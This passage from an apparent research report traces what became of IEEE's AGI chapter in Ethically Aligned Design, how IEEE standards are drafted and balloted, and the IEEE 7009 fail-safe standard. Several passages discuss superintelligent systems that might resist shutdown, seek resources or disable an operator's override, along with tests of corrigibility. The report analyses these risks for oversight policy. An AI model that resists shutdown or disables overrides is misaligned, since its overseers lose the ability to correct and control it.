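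Timing accounts for some of the difference. The panel answered in April and May 2026, and the AI Futures Project shortened its forecast in November, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Before the update, even the project author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, all of the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The panel's dates would probably be earlier if it answered again now, though nobody knows by how much. The size of the change also shows how much the project's forecast depends on one line of evidence.

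The 2017 forecast of "this century" is compatible with both 2026 forecasts, but it covered 83 years, so it gave a team little help in deciding when to act. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, the companies that now lead the field can no longer delay if they are to follow the committee's advice to begin early. If the panel's dates are right, they would have about twenty years to work on the remaining problems.

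### Comments on Version 2

IEEE collected more than 300 pages of comments on Version 2. The contributor list in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* has just over seventy entries, including sixteen groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. It also includes Intel, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and GoodAI, a Czech company that was trying to build general AI. Staff from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had helped to write the AGI chapter, but none of the three organizations is on the list.

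Two of the earliest commenters disagreed about oversight. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, listed industries that had regulated themselves badly, from banking to tobacco, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased checks by third parties. Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources, thought governance should empower individuals instead of relying on watchdogs. The AGI committee took a middle position. It wanted outside expertise on review boards but left companies to set them up, so Nippoldt would presumably have found the boards too weak.

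Rivoire also argued that frightening people does not work, and asked IEEE to "stop the imagery of men and robots taking over". Artificial General Intelligence Inc. had made a similar complaint a year earlier, but Rivoire was criticising the pictures and supported the guide's aims.

Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, sent eighteen detailed comments in January 2018. Vlad's general advice was to extend the safety practices engineers already used for automated systems. One of these, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Engineers can apply this test to a driverless train because they know how often trains with drivers crash. It is much harder to apply to AGI, which would have no comparable predecessor.

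Vlad was also sceptical about transparency. Developers often use AI on problems that are too complex for people, Vlad argued, so people may be unable to understand the solutions even if they can inspect every part of the system. This is a serious problem for the committee's goal of making a system's reasoning understandable to its operators. Vlad proposed treating it as a trade-off between risk and benefit that the people affected should help decide. That is reasonable for a medical program whose patients can give or refuse consent, but much less practical when a failure could affect everyone.

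One comment, from Vlad, appears to concern the committee's advice to consider safety early and make systems safe by design. Vlad agreed with it in theory but wrote that companies often neglect such advice even for existing systems, usually because managers worry about schedules and costs. Competition and customers create this pressure, so Vlad wanted laws or economic measures to make companies bear the cost of the accidents they cause.

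Suppose six months of extra testing would cost a company $5 million and prevent a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million, so the testing is worthwhile for society. A company that does not have to pay for the damage saves $5 million by skipping the testing. If the law makes the company pay for the damage, testing becomes the cheaper choice.

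This was a real gap in the chapter, because the committee had told research teams what to do without giving their employers a financial reason to allow it. But liability works only for damage a company can afford. A company with 20 billion dollars can lose no more than that, whether its AI causes 20 billion dollars of harm or a thousand times as much. For the largest risks, the threat of paying afterwards is too weak to replace rules that apply before a system is built or released.

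## The chapter's absence from the 2019 First Edition

IEEE published the First Edition in March 2019, about fifteen months after Version 2. In one paragraph of the acknowledgements, IEEE wrote that "for timing reasons" it had not been able to include the chapters of three committees, on AGI and ASI, autonomous weapons, and extended reality. Extended reality, IEEE's new name for mixed reality, covers virtual reality and technologies that add computer images to a person's view of the physical world.

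In the same paragraph, IEEE thanked the committees' leaders, including Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah, and called the work "ongoing". It said the chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once they "have completed their review and been accepted by IEEE". So the chapters had not finished review by March 2019, and IEEE had not announced that it was rejecting any of them.

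"Timing reasons" is vague. The committees may have been late with their revisions, the reviewers may have been slow, or IEEE may have been unwilling to postpone the book. IEEE gave the same reason for all three chapters and did not say how far along each one was.

There is no sign of a quarrel with the AGI committee. The First Edition still lists Bourgon and Mallah among the committee chairs, and Mallah on the Initiative's executive committee.

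Readers who skipped the acknowledgements could easily have missed the change. *Ethically Aligned Design Report Offers Guidelines for AI* (Pretz, 2019) announced the edition to IEEE's members without mentioning the missing chapters, though it was only a few paragraphs long.

### The review and the board's endorsement

The two drafts had contained "candidate recommendations" because, as IEEE explained in 2019, the committees were still debating and weighing options. For the First Edition it put the chapters through a vetting process and dropped the word "candidate". Its description of the process, at the back of the book, names four considerations:

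- whether the chapters were consistent with one another
- how mature each chapter was
- whether the text agreed with IEEE's existing policy statements
- whether IEEE could remain "neutral―and thus credible" in areas where it was likely to become active

The last of these makes sense for an organisation that writes standards. Companies with competing interests have to work together on a standard, and some might not trust the process if IEEE had already recommended a rival's approach.

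IEEE did not define maturity, or explain who applied the criteria or whether a chapter could fail one and still be included. John Havens, the Initiative's executive director, discussed the review in a June 2020 interview with Kent Bye, host of the podcast Voices of VR. Havens recalled that about 900 people saw the final text before publication and gave a lot of feedback. He was speaking for himself, not IEEE, and did not mention the AGI chapter.

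Dropping "candidate" raised the standard for a chapter like this one. A finished recommendation for review boards ought to settle who appoints the members, though a draft can leave that for readers to suggest. The AGI committee had not settled it in either draft. Other parts of its advice, such as sharing debugging tools, would have needed little further work.

The Board of Governors, the Standards Association's highest governing body, then passed its resolution, which endorsed the First Edition, thanked the Initiative's members, and commended their process for reaching "extraordinary consensus" in less than three years. According to the resolution, the experts were still "in the process of final editing and publishing" the book, so the board endorsed a text that could still change.

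IEEE also describes the endorsement inconsistently. In the resolution, the board "endorses and offers" the First Edition, but in a notice on the next page it commends the process and offers the work for consideration, without the word "endorses". The board therefore probably did not check and adopt each recommendation. Even so, its resolution gave IEEE more reason to be careful about what went into the book. A claim that some AGI designs might be impossible to align was the opinion of a few volunteers when it appeared in the drafts, but in the First Edition governments would have read it in a book that the board had endorsed.

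### What happened to the three chapters

The extended reality chapter came out first. Bye dates the First Edition to 25 March 2019 and this chapter to 19 May 2020, almost fourteen months later. In a summary of its work that year, IEEE (2020) called it a new chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The chapter covers how extended reality affects social life, mental health, education, the arts and privacy.

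IEEE set up a group to continue the chapter's work on extended reality. The group's white papers include one on the loss of anonymity and another on virtual clones of real people, and *Ethical Considerations of Extended Reality (XR)* introduces the series. IEEE also has a standards project on how to assess the ethics of extended reality products, and it says the project's approach uses *Ethically Aligned Design*.

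The autonomous weapons chapter had a less direct successor. In 2021 an independent group under the Standards Association's auspices produced a report on the ethical and technical challenges of such weapons. In 2024 IEEE published *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, a white paper on military systems. It sets out the technical points people need to consider, from a system's development to its use, to meet legal requirements and establish who is responsible.

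The white paper builds on both the 2021 report and *Ethically Aligned Design*. It dates the guide to 2019 but links to Version 2, which still had the weapons chapter. IEEE continued to address the subject but apparently dropped the chapter, and it does not present the 2021 report or the white paper as the missing chapter. IEEE says the group behind the white paper has no standards or active standards projects.

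Two brief web searches found no later version of the AGI chapter, either in *Ethically Aligned Design* or as a separate IEEE publication. They could have missed a version, perhaps one under another title. But the extended reality chapter is easy to find, and IEEE announced it. IEEE's 2020 summary mentions neither of the other two missing chapters.

In 2023 the executive committee agreed to renew the Initiative, and IEEE describes plans for a report on AI governance that would promote "Safety by Design". This project is separate from the AGI committee's work, though the phrase is close to the committee's "safe by design".

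The 2017 text of the AGI chapter is still available, because IEEE continues to offer both drafts and links to them from the First Edition. According to IEEE, the drafts also informed its work with the United Nations, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Officials there could have read the AGI chapter, but that does not show that anyone used it.

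### Possible reasons for the omission

Timing is the only reason IEEE gave for the AGI chapter's absence. Its criteria included maturity and neutrality, but IEEE did not say that the chapter had failed on either, and it did not mention controversy in its account. Any explanation based on immaturity, lack of neutrality or controversy is an inference.

The best evidence that the AGI chapter was left out because it was late concerns a different chapter. Havens told Bye that the extended reality chapter came out later because "there were still some updates being made" to it. He did not give this explanation for the AGI chapter, which had already appeared in two public drafts. The AGI committee had also received two rounds of comments, while four of the five chapters that were new in Version 2 were ready for the First Edition after only one round.

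IEEE's explanation is still plausible for March 2019. The committee had only six members in 2016, most of them with demanding jobs elsewhere. Even with more time, such a small group of volunteers could easily have missed a deadline that larger committees met.

Lateness alone cannot explain why the chapter is still unpublished more than seven years after the First Edition. If it had needed only as long as the chapter on extended reality, it would have come out in 2020. Perhaps the committee stopped working on it, or IEEE did not accept the revised text. The field was also changing so quickly that a chapter from 2017 would soon have needed rewriting. IEEE's published account does not establish which of these happened.

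Immaturity is harder to judge because the chapter was mature in some ways and not in others. Its main arguments had hardly changed between the drafts, and in Version 1 it had far more references than any other chapter. But it concerned systems that did not exist yet, and some of its advice could not be tested. IEEE wanted readers of the First Edition to check a specific product against the relevant issues and recommendations, as a simple form of impact assessment. The maker of a care robot could do that with the chapter on personal data, but would have found little to check in a chapter on superintelligence. Some participants in the Japanese workshops had made much the same complaint in 2017.

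A chapter can also be late because it is immature. If reviewers decide that it needs another six months and the book is due in three, it will miss the deadline. IEEE could therefore truthfully have cited timing whether or not the chapter was immature.

Controversy is an obvious possible reason for the omission, particularly of the weapons chapter. Righetti (2018) described how ten non-governmental organisations had formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and demanded a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The article was the first in a series for an IEEE committee on robotics ethics, which promised an "objective and balanced treatment". At least one part of IEEE was therefore wary of appearing to take sides on weapons, but this does not show that anyone removed the chapter to avoid controversy.

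Controversy is a poor explanation for why IEEE left out the chapters on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality. Extended reality raises serious privacy questions, but it was far less divisive than autonomous weapons. The AGI chapter did have critics, and Artificial General Intelligence Inc. accused IEEE of spreading fear in January 2017, but IEEE still included the chapter in the next draft.

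Neutrality is also a doubtful explanation, because the prospect of standards work did not automatically rule out a chapter. IEEE was already active in many of the areas the First Edition covers, and the edition's transparency principle refers readers to the standards project P7001. IEEE also published the extended reality chapter and has a standards project on the same subject.

Neutrality could still have mattered more with AGI, because experts disagreed about whether the central danger was real. Most engineers would agree that people should be able to find out why a machine made a decision, but many would not have agreed in 2019 that a capable machine might seek resources and resist shutdown. IEEE would have taken a side in a scientific dispute by endorsing that view. Nothing IEEE published shows that its reviewers thought this way.

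Most likely, a small committee did not get its chapter through review in time, and afterwards neither the committee nor IEEE had enough reason to finish the work. This is a guess that fits IEEE's statement and the silence that followed, but a reviewer's report or a co-chair's recollection could easily overturn it.

### What the First Edition kept

IEEE intended the general principles to apply to "all types" of autonomous and intelligent systems, which would include AGI if anyone built it. But neither the chapter on the principles nor the conceptual framework before it mentions AGI or superintelligence. The word "existential" appears in them only in the name of a contributor's employer, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. IEEE also does not explain the long-term effects on societal well-being that it lists in its statement of purpose.

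Some of the AGI committee's concerns do have counterparts in these two chapters.

| The AGI committee's advice | Nearest passage in the framework or general principles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity | Advances should serve all people, not only small groups, one nation or a corporation | Covers every system and does not single out superintelligence |
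| Build corrigible systems | Keep systems under human control, and let operators override them | Does not consider a system that resists |
| Make a system's reasoning understandable | Make the basis of each decision discoverable | Explains particular decisions, not how a more capable system would behave |
| Set up review boards for ambitious projects | Set up standards and regulatory bodies to protect human rights | Concerns the use of systems more than research |
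| Develop contained test environments | No counterpart | |
| Increase safety research as capability rises | No counterpart | |

The passage on shared benefit closely resembles the last Asilomar principle, which the AGI committee had cited in 2017, and is just as vague about how to divide the gains.

The First Edition also still supports human control, quite strongly. In its discussion of human rights, it recommends that systems "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". The summary of the law chapter calls on governments and industry to identify decisions that they should never delegate to machines. IEEE also recommended against giving machines rights equal to human rights "for the foreseeable future", although Artificial General Intelligence Inc. had proposed the opposite for sapient machines.

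Under the principle on competence, operators should know when to overrule a system, and its makers should give them a way to do so, because operators can come to trust a system so much that they stop questioning it. Makers should also guard against incompetent operators, for example by restricting what novices can do or having the system shut down in risky conditions. A hospital could follow this advice by letting only trained staff change the settings of a machine that doses patients, and by training them to spot a dose that looks wrong.

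This is good advice for a machine that stops when someone presses the button, but a competent operator with a clear policy on overrides can do little if the system has already disabled the override. The First Edition's principle is concerned with operators who may be careless or poorly trained, whereas the AGI committee saw the main weakness in the system's own objective.

Under the principle on misuse, makers of A/IS "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks" of systems in operation. IEEE's explanation is about people who misuse machines, by hacking driverless cars, exploiting personal data or taking advantage of vulnerable users, though the principle's wording is broad enough to include loss of control. Its example of a manipulated system is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that copied the offensive language of its users. IEEE also recommended that credible experts help to "minimize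 unwarranted fear about A/IS".

The words "in operation" also matter, because the AGI committee wanted precautions to begin during research. A developer could fully comply with the principle on misuse and still take no precautions with a model in training.

One recommendation under accountability also serves the AGI committee's purposes. IEEE wanted makers and operators to register the main features of each system, including its training data and its "optimization goals, loss functions, and reward functions", the formulas that score its results. After the cleaning robot broke the vase, an investigator could look up the robot's formula in the register and find the omission. Neither draft of the AGI chapter had proposed such a register.

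A register would reveal less about a system that learned the wrong thing from a good formula, because the fault would be in the trained system, not the entry. The First Edition also presents the register as a way to identify who is legally responsible. That is useful after an ordinary accident, but the AGI committee was concerned with failures that might leave nobody able to put things right.

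## How recommendations could become IEEE standards

IEEE expected some of *Ethically Aligned Design* to end up in its standards. In both Version 2 and the First Edition, it wrote that people would probably select material from the guide and submit it to IEEE's formal processes. For that material to become a standard, someone has to propose a project, find a sponsor, write a draft and get it through a vote. A concern about AGI could be added at several of these steps and dropped at most of them.

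### From an idea to a project

Every project needs a sponsor, usually the standards committee of one of IEEE's technical societies, such as the Computer Society or the Reliability Society. The sponsor supervises the whole project and then maintains the standard. People with an idea for a standard may first form a study group to decide whether it is worth writing. Under IEEE's operations manual, the group has six months from its first meeting to submit a project authorization request (PAR), and the sponsor can extend this once by six months.

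A committee called NesCom examines each PAR and advises the Standards Board, which decides. The work is mostly routine. In IEEE SA's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025), for example, the committee advised the board to end a project on energy storage for starting stationary engines and to approve changes to one on privacy in Wi-Fi.

Concerns about AGI are most easily dropped at this stage, because the PAR fixes the project's scope. If a PAR covers warehouse robots, a participant can ask for a rule about robots that block a fire exit, but a rule about AI laboratories losing control of a model would need a different project or a board-approved change to the PAR. The AGI committee would also have had to persuade a society to supervise its project for years.

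A project has four years to finish, but sponsors can ask for extensions. The PAR for IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical concerns in system design, is dated 30 June 2016, and the board approved the standard on 16 June 2021, almost five years later (IEEE, 2021).

### Writing the draft and voting on it

A working group writes the draft. Its meetings must be open to anyone interested, participants must disclose their employers and other affiliations, and the sponsor must watch for any person, company or interest group dominating the work. A few people worried about AGI could therefore have joined a relevant group, but they would have had to persuade its other members.

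A separate balloting group then votes. Anyone with an interest in the standard can join by paying the fees that come with voting rights, as long as they do so before the ballot opens. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. For it to succeed:

- at least 75 percent of the group must return a ballot
- fewer than 30 percent of the returned ballots may be abstentions
- at least 75 percent of the votes for or against must be in favour, leaving out votes against that come without comments

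Suppose a group has 100 members and 80 return a ballot. Of those, 10 abstain, 52 approve and 18 vote against with comments. Approval is 52 out of 70, or 74.3 percent, just short of the 75 percent threshold. If two of the 18 had voted against without commenting, their votes would not count towards the approval rate, and the draft would pass the threshold with 52 out of 68, or 76.5 percent.

So an objector who thinks a draft neglects loss of control has to explain what should change. A small group of objectors can't block a draft, however good their comments are. If all six members of the 2016 AGI committee had voted against this draft and the other 64 voters had approved it, it would have passed with 91 percent approval.

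The working group, or part of it, must consider every comment and explain any that it rejects. It must also try to win over people who voted no, but it does not have to make the changes they want. If it makes substantial changes, the balloting group votes again. Members of the public cannot vote but can comment during the first 60 days, though they have to buy the draft to read it.

Voters can comment on any part of a draft until it reaches 75 percent approval. After that, their comments must concern changed text, text affected by the changes, or an unresolved objection. If a voter notices only at that stage that nobody considered a system resisting shutdown, the group can rule a comment about this out of scope and leave it for a future revision.

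A review committee, RevCom, then looks at the result and the remaining objections before the Standards Board decides. By this stage the text is largely settled. In May 2024 the board approved IEEE 7009, the standard on fail-safe design, in the same batch as standards on household appliance data and natural gas markets (IEEE SA, 2024).

Even after a draft passes its first ballot, the remaining steps can take most of a year. The draft of P7012, on privacy terms that machines can read, had passed its first ballot by April 2025, according to *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 77 Meeting Minutes* (2025), from the Standards Committee of IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT). The board approved the standard on 4 November, and IEEE (2026) published it on 20 January 2026, more than eight years after the project began.

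A published standard can stay active for ten years without a revision. After that, IEEE may move it to inactive status, meaning nobody is checking whether it is still accurate. Before then, a balloting group can vote to withdraw it, or a sponsor can open a project to amend part of it or replace the whole text. Ten years is a long time in AI, and a standard that IEEE had approved alongside Version 1 in December 2016 would only now be due for revision.

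### Shall, should and may

IEEE's manual for standards writers defines fixed meanings for a few verbs. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" a permission. "Can" means only that something is possible.

A standard for delivery robots might contain these sentences:

- The robot shall stop within two seconds of losing its camera signal.
- The robot should warn people nearby before it stops.
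- The robot may finish crossing a road before it stops.

A robot that takes three seconds to stop on an ordinary pavement does not conform, but one that stops in time without a warning does, because the warning is only recommended. The third sentence makes an exception because a robot that stops in the middle of a road could cause an accident.

Working groups can bargain over these verbs. If some voters object to a requirement that developers "shall" test whether a system resists shutdown, the group may win their approval by changing "shall" to "should". The standard would still recommend the test, but a developer could skip it and claim to conform.

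The concern could also end up in a part of the document that sets no requirements. IEEE calls text "normative" if it defines what conformity means and "informative" if it only provides information. Introductions and most notes are informative, so a standard could describe the dangers of AGI in its introduction without requiring anything of AGI developers.

### Which committees inspired the projects

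The First Edition lists fourteen projects, P7000 to P7013, on pages 285 and 286. It names the society that supported each project and, for eight of them, the *Ethically Aligned Design* committee that inspired it. The personal data committee is credited with four of the eight and the AGI committee with none. P7009 is listed only as supported by the Reliability Society.

| Project | Subject | Opened | Sponsoring society | Credited committee | Status in late 2026 |
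|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | 30 June 2016 | Computer | Methods | Published 2021 |
| P7001 | Transparency | 2016 | Vehicular Technology | General principles | Published (IEEE 7001-2021) |
| P7002 | Data privacy | 2016 | Computer | Personal data | Published (IEEE 7002-2022) |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | 2017 | Computer | None | Published (IEEE 7003-2024) |
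| P7004 | Child and student data | 2017 | Computer | Personal data | Unclear |
| P7005 | Employer data | 2017 | Computer | Personal data | Published (IEEE 7005-2021) |
| P7006 | Personal data AI agents | 2017 | Computer | Personal data | Unclear |
| P7007 | Definitions and concepts for ethical robotics | 18 May 2017 | Robotics and Automation | None | Published 2021 |
| P7008 | Nudging by machines | 15 June 2017 | Robotics and Automation | Affective computing | In progress |
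| P7009 | Fail-safe design | 15 June 2017 | Reliability | None | Published 2024 |
| P7010 | Well-being metrics | 2017 | Systems, Man, and Cybernetics | Well-being | Published (IEEE 7010-2020) |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | By 2019 | Social Implications of Technology | None | Probably in progress |
| P7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | 6 December 2017 | Social Implications of Technology | None | Published 2026 |
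| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | By 2019 | Social Implications of Technology | None | Working group dissolved 2019 |

The exact opening dates come from IEEE's project pages, such as IEEE (2021) for P7007. Several of the years come from *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020).

At least nine of the fourteen projects produced a published document. P7008 was still open more than nine years after it began, according to IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*. P7011 had only an acting chair when its sponsor last listed it. The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee dissolved P7013's working group after a long discussion of the project's PAR, leadership and prospects, according to the committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 13 Minutes* (2019). The committee still wanted work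 on facial analysis to continue and planned to review whether to withdraw or reword the PAR. P7013 is missing from the sponsor's later list, but that does not prove that IEEE formally withdrew it.

Other IEEE documents do not credit P7009 to the AGI committee either. The IEEE Global Initiative's *Executive Summary* of Version 2 names no committee for any project and credits the two drafts and the Initiative's members with inspiring the whole series. The announcement of new projects carried by IP-Watch (2017) does the same in looser terms. IEEE (2024) adds the Computer Society as a joint sponsor on its page for the finished standard. In *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group, also places the standard among the Initiative's work without naming a committee.

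The project had close ties to the Initiative's leaders. A copy of the PAR, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), lists John Havens's email address as the submitter's and names Danit Gal as the working group's chair. Havens was the Initiative's executive director, and by the end of 2017 Gal sat on its executive committee with Richard Mallah, the AGI committee's co-chair. Mallah could easily have discussed the idea with them, but none of these documents shows that he did.

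The AGI committee had recommended fail-safes six months before the board approved the project. This is weak evidence of influence, because fail-safe design is much older than AI. Nineteenth-century trains already had brakes that came on automatically when they lost air pressure.

Eight of the Initiative's thirteen chapter committees are not credited with a project, including the law committee, which wrote the longest chapter, so the missing credit doesn't show that IEEE singled out AGI. Being left out of the First Edition didn't rule out standards work either. Monique Morrow, who co-chaired the extended reality committee, now leads the project on that subject and another on the metaverse, according to IEEE's *Society for Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee*.

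### What the AGI chapter would have needed

The AGI committee addressed its advice to research teams and the institutions that employ them. A standard has to apply to a defined product or process that an assessor can check, so advice about an institution's processes can qualify. IEEE 7000, for instance, sets out steps that an organisation of any size can follow when designing a system.

The bigger problem is vagueness, which also affects the First Edition's advice on transparency. Fisher and colleagues concluded that nobody could certify a system against that advice. To check whether a company had put "much more effort" into safety research, an assessor would need to know how much effort was enough and how to measure the capability that the research should keep up with.

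Review boards would be the easiest of the committee's proposals to standardise. A standard could require a company to appoint a board, set qualifications for its members, list the events that trigger a review and keep records of its decisions. IEEE's rules allow a general requirement for independent assessment on safety grounds, although a standard cannot specify which assessor to use. An assessor could confirm from the records that the board met when required, but would find it harder to judge whether the board asked good questions.

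IEEE has since opened a similar project, the P7999 series, on ethics oversight inside organisations that work with AI. Separate parts cover the qualifications of individuals and the certification of organisations. By April 2025 the working group had met several times and formed two subgroups. The project shows that a proposal for review boards can fit the standards process, though there is no sign that it came from the AGI chapter.

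A standard could also cover part of corrigibility by requiring a model to stop in at least 999 of 1,000 tests after receiving a verified order. Biyani and colleagues have already run tests of this kind. Such tests measure only the simplest part of corrigibility, so the standard would leave out much of what worried the committee.

Fisher and colleagues identified a more general difficulty. Certification often assumes that a system has a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify all of them in advance, and that the set will not change while the system is in use. These assumptions are reasonable for a lift, but all three may fail for the systems that worried the AGI committee, which might find strategies their makers had not foreseen or become more capable unexpectedly. A standard could instead require developers to keep looking for new hazards and to repeat their assessment whenever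 a system's capability jumps. However, a company could follow this process carefully and still miss a serious hazard.

Some of the chapter probably does not belong in a standard. IEEE excludes mainly contractual or commercial terms from its standards, which seems to rule out a promise to share the profits of superintelligence. "Safe by design" is a technical idea, but nobody has a reliable test for it.

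IEEE can publish a trial-use standard when a subject is not yet ready for an ordinary one. It lasts at most three years, during which people try it out and send comments. IEEE suggests this format for technology so new that the concepts have to develop along with it. A trial-use standard still needs a PAR, a sponsor and a successful ballot. The format might have suited the AGI committee's proposal for shared test environments in 2017, when researchers were already building simple environments but had not agreed on what a good result would look like.

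## IEEE 7009, the standard on fail-safe design

IEEE 7009 deals with what happens after an autonomous system goes wrong. The AGI committee had also recommended fail-safes, so if any standard in the 7000 series carried the committee's technical advice forward, it is most likely this one.

### Seven years of work

The project request, submitted from John Havens's address, is dated 5 May 2017. IEEE approved it on 15 June, with Danit Gal as the working group's first chair. IEEE explained in the request that a system that keeps operating after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment, and that developers needed clear technical criteria for ending a failed operation safely. The request mentions "intended" as well as unintended malfunctions, which seems to include sabotage.

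The organisers expected about 30 participants, a first ballot in December 2018 and a finished text by October 2019. According to Wallace, the working group's current chair, the ballot ran from November 2023 to March 2024. The board approved the standard on 20 May 2024, about four and a half years behind schedule, and IEEE published it on 5 July.

In October 2021, while the draft was unfinished, eight people including Gal and Wallace presented a progress paper, *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2022). It named three causes of failure: environmental stresses, a system's inadequate model of its environment, and worn components. For example, rain might blind a robot's camera, its map might lack a new flight of steps, or a wheel bearing might fail. The second cause overlaps with the AGI committee's concern about systems facing conditions unlike those in training.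 The paper did not list a badly chosen objective, which was the committee's main worry.

The group had some contact with people who thought about advanced AI. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* lists an affiliation with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Gal then worked. Elsewhere in IEEE there was some impatience with speculation about robots. In the November 2017 announcement of P7009 and other new projects, carried by IP-Watch, Satoshi Tadokoro, president of the Robotics and Automation Society, regretted that "incorrect information from fiction and imagination" had entered the public debate. His society did not sponsor P7009, and he did not mention the AGI committee in the remark.

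### The scale that disappeared

In the 2017 request, IEEE promised a way to test how safely a system fails and to certify the result "on a scale from weak to strong". It also promised instructions for improving a system that did badly. The scope of the published standard omits both promises but is otherwise unchanged. It describes a baseline of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms, for developers, users and regulators.

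A scale would have let buyers compare products. Suppose testers cause the same 100 failures in two delivery robots, and one reaches a safe state 90 times and the other 99 times. The second robot looks stronger, unless it rolled into traffic the one time it didn't reach a safe state. A fair grade would have to account for how likely and how serious each failure is, and those estimates for a delivery robot would not apply to an insulin pump. That may be why IEEE dropped the promise of a scale, though it gives no reason. The standard could still contain some way of measuring performance.

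A European standards catalogue still describes the finished standard using IEEE's 2017 wording, so its readers would expect a certification scale that is no longer in the published scope.

### What the standard covers

The 43-page text is free through IEEE's GET programme, which opens selected standards to the public. Wallace calls it a "requirement-based framework" for design, so a developer that ignored one of its requirements could not claim to conform.

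IEEE's catalogue entries, Wallace's introduction and the summary of the progress paper describe the standard's purpose and vocabulary but do not reproduce its clauses. They are good evidence of what the standard covers, but a reader can only infer particular requirements from them, such as which records a developer must keep.

IEEE (2024) indexes the standard under several common machine-safety terms, including "hazardous situations", "unacceptable risk" and "residual risk". *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) explains how ISO 12100, an international standard for machinery, relates these terms. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a hot surface. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes within reach of it, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, so a machine can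 be safe and still occasionally hurt someone if somebody has judged the residual risk (the risk that remains after precautions) acceptable. The index also includes "responsible stakeholder", so the standard probably covers who is responsible for such decisions.

Two other index terms, "anomalous behavior" and "onset of behavior", suggest that detection is based on a system's behavior as well as on which part has broken. That would be useful, since a robot can drive into a pond even when all its components work. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* describes P7009 more narrowly, as a way to verify that a fail-safe works for every fault in the "intended fault model", the set of faults that the designers planned for. If this narrower description is right, a developer could conform without considering any fault outside that set.

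### The evidence base

The working group used a list of published sources to help it review drafts. Wallace compiled the list from a larger collection of literature that was originally a tool for decisions in industry. Sources that matched any of about forty search terms, such as "anomal", "fail", "harm" and "risk", were then reviewed for inclusion. The list had 263 sources when the group formalised it in December 2022, and 322 by June 2023. The released version has 505, about a fifth of the larger collection, though some were included for a follow-on project and not for the 2024 standard.

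| Type of source | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic syntheses | 365 | 72% |
| Individual studies | 70 | 14% |
| Standards | 44 | 9% |
| Summaries | 20 | 4% |
| Operational systems | 6 | 1% |

Most titles in the list, *7009X EB*, concern fault detection, software monitoring, machine reliability and learning from accidents. The list includes the inquiries into the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. It also includes a well-known spoof from a medical journal, a systematic review that found no randomised trials of parachutes.

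No title on the list is about AGI, superintelligence, alignment, corrigibility or safe interruption (ways to stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid being stopped). The entries closest to these topics are surveys of machine ethics and of methods for keeping an AI system within set rules while it runs, some work on "black swans" (extreme, surprising events), and a survey of machine-learning researchers' views on AI governance. One paper on trust in machines has a title that plays on the lines of HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list includes three finished standards from the 7000 series besides IEEE 7009, but no edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*.

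The obstacle was probably the collection rather than the search terms. One of the terms was "safe", so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would presumably have come up if it had been in the collection. The collection consisted largely of literature reviews, which favours older fields like fault detection, with decades of papers to review, over newer ones like alignment.

Wallace warns that a source's presence in the list does not show that it influenced the standard. By the same reasoning, the absence of AI safety papers does not show that nobody in the group had read them. The group had also worked for more than five years before formalising the list. The list is better evidence of the group's background in engineering dependable machines.

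### A delivery robot that loses its sensors

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, when its distance sensors fail. The steps below come from ordinary safety engineering, and the standard may divide the work differently.

The developers begin with the hazardous situations. A robot that cannot see might hit a pedestrian, roll into the road or block a ramp that a wheelchair user needs.

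Next they need a way to detect the failure. A common device is the watchdog timer, which restarts a processor if its software stops responding for a set time. A similar timer can watch each sensor and apply the brakes when the data stop. The set time matters a great deal. If the robot moves at speed *v*, waits *t* seconds before reacting and then slows at a rate *a*, it travels

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

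before it stops. With a wait of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the distance is 0.3 + 0.75, or 1.05 metres. With a wait of two seconds it is 3.75 metres. If the last good reading showed three metres of clear pavement, the first robot stops in time and the second may not.

A timer can detect a sensor that has stopped sending data, but not a muddy one that is still sending it. To catch the muddy one, developers can fit three sensors and let the robot move forward only when all three report a clear path. If each sensor wrongly reports a clear path 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million readings. But fog would affect all three at once, so their errors would not be independent and the calculation no longer holds. Ariane 5 had two guidance units, one as a backup, but they ran the same software and failed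 on the same calculation within a tenth of a second of each other.

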